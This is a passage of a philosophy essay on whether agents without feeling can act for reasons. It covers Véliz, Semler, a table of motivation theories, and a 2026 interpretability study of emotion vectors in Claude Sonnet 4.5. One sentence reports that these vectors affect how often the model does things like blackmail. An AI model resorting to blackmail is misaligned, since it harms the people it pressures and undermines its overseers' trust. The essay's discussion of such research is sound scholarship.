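Her example is a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy groceries. She says the robot is following an instruction and isn't responding to a reason. It has no desires, and it doesn't know what it is like to have aching arms. The feelings she means are pleasure, pain and the emotions, so her argument would apply to Vulcans too.

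Véliz also holds that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt pain. Jo Cameron, who doesn't feel physical pain, is a problem for this claim, since it would be strange to say that she can't understand why it is wrong to hit people. Véliz could reply that Cameron knows from her other feelings what it is for something to matter. That requirement is more plausible but much weaker. It is also unclear how knowing about pain would help with a lost wallet, since the owner might never notice it was gone.

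According to Véliz, you can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only reprogram it. This fairly described the software that sorted job applications in 2021. But people now argue with language models, which are trained to predict text, and the models often change their answers. They may be responding to the argument as a reason, or only producing the kind of reply that usually follows an argument. Véliz needs a further argument to rule out the possibility that they are responding to reasons.

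Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, takes the opposite side. Semler imagines a robot with every sophisticated capacity except consciousness, and argues that it could act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality. Acting for reasons requires beliefs and desires, and Semler thinks neither has to involve experience. A woman who packs her passport for Zurich believes Switzerland is a country, but believing it doesn't feel like anything to her. A teacher who wants a marker for the whiteboard needn't feel anything either, and Semler says the same of her underlying desire to share what she knows.

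These examples have the same weakness as Chalmers's. Both women are conscious, so the examples show only that someone who has feelings can have a desire without feeling it at the time. Semler also objects to theories that explain desire by pleasure, because if getting what you want causes pleasure, the pleasure is an effect of the desire and can't be the desire itself. Smithies and Weiss can agree, because they identify a basic desire with a disposition to cause feelings and not only with the feelings.

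Semler's robot is still a useful test. If it took a lost wallet back and found another way to the owner's house when a street was closed, we would have the same evidence of a motivational state as we have for the finder, but no evidence that it felt anything.

Researchers can also look inside a real system. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, which also published the research. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. To find a pattern of activity, or *vector*, for each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity across that emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions.

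The vectors responded to more than emotional words. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, the vectors' activity changed as the researchers raised the stated dose from safe to dangerous.

Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the vectors affect what the model says it prefers. They took 64 activities and asked the model to choose between the two in every possible pair, in both orders, which made 4,032 questions. From the answers they gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Next they added an emotion vector to the model's internal activity as it processed half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Under the usual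 Elo formula, an activity that is *d* points ahead of another wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

If two activities started with equal scores, raising the first activity's score by 212 points would make the model choose it about 77% of the time, while lowering that score by 303 points instead would make the model choose it about 15% of the time.

So the model has internal representations of emotions, and these affect its choices. Sofroniew and colleagues found that they also affect how often it does things like blackmail. They call these patterns "functional emotions" and say the patterns don't imply that the model experiences anything. They compare the model to an author writing a character. A novelist has to keep a character's desperation in mind, and it affects every line the character speaks, but the novelist may be calm. The comparison doesn't prove that the model feels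 nothing. The experiment measured internal activity and answers, and both could be the same with or without feeling.

The results don't show that the model acts for reasons, either. When the researchers added the "blissful" vector, they made an activity more attractive to the model without giving the model a reason to choose it, much as a drug might give a train passenger something like respect. The Tylenol example is closer to responding to a reason, because a dangerous dose is a reason to get help. But the model could represent the danger without having any goal of its own. Choosing between two options is also weaker evidence of a goal than finding another way to the owner's house, as the robot does.

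### What each account implies

The table applies the main accounts of motivation to the malaria researcher, who is conscious but has no pleasant or unpleasant states. A being with no experience at all would differ from her most clearly on Coetsee's account, because it couldn't feel the pull of a reason.

| Account | What she would lack | Could she act for a reason? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hume | Passions, and so any ends | No |
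| Desire as a disposition to act (Smith in 1987) | Nothing that a desire needs | Yes |
| Sinhababu | The pleasure and displeasure that human desires cause | Perhaps, since his theory covers only human beings as they are |
| Nagel and May | Nothing essential | Yes, if recognising a reason can give her a desire |
| Velleman | Nothing essential | Yes, if she wants to act in accordance with reasons |
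| Smithies and Weiss | Basic desires | Perhaps, if she has good grounds for her beliefs about value |
| Coetsee | Emotions, but not necessarily the felt pull of a reason | Yes, if she can feel that pull |
| Chalmers | "Humean" desires | Yes, from a judgement that something is important |
| Véliz | The ability to value anything | Not for a moral reason |
| Intellectualist Kant | Respect, which only accompanies the motive | Yes |
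| Affectivist Kant | Respect, the only moral incentive | Not for a moral reason, unless her will is holy |
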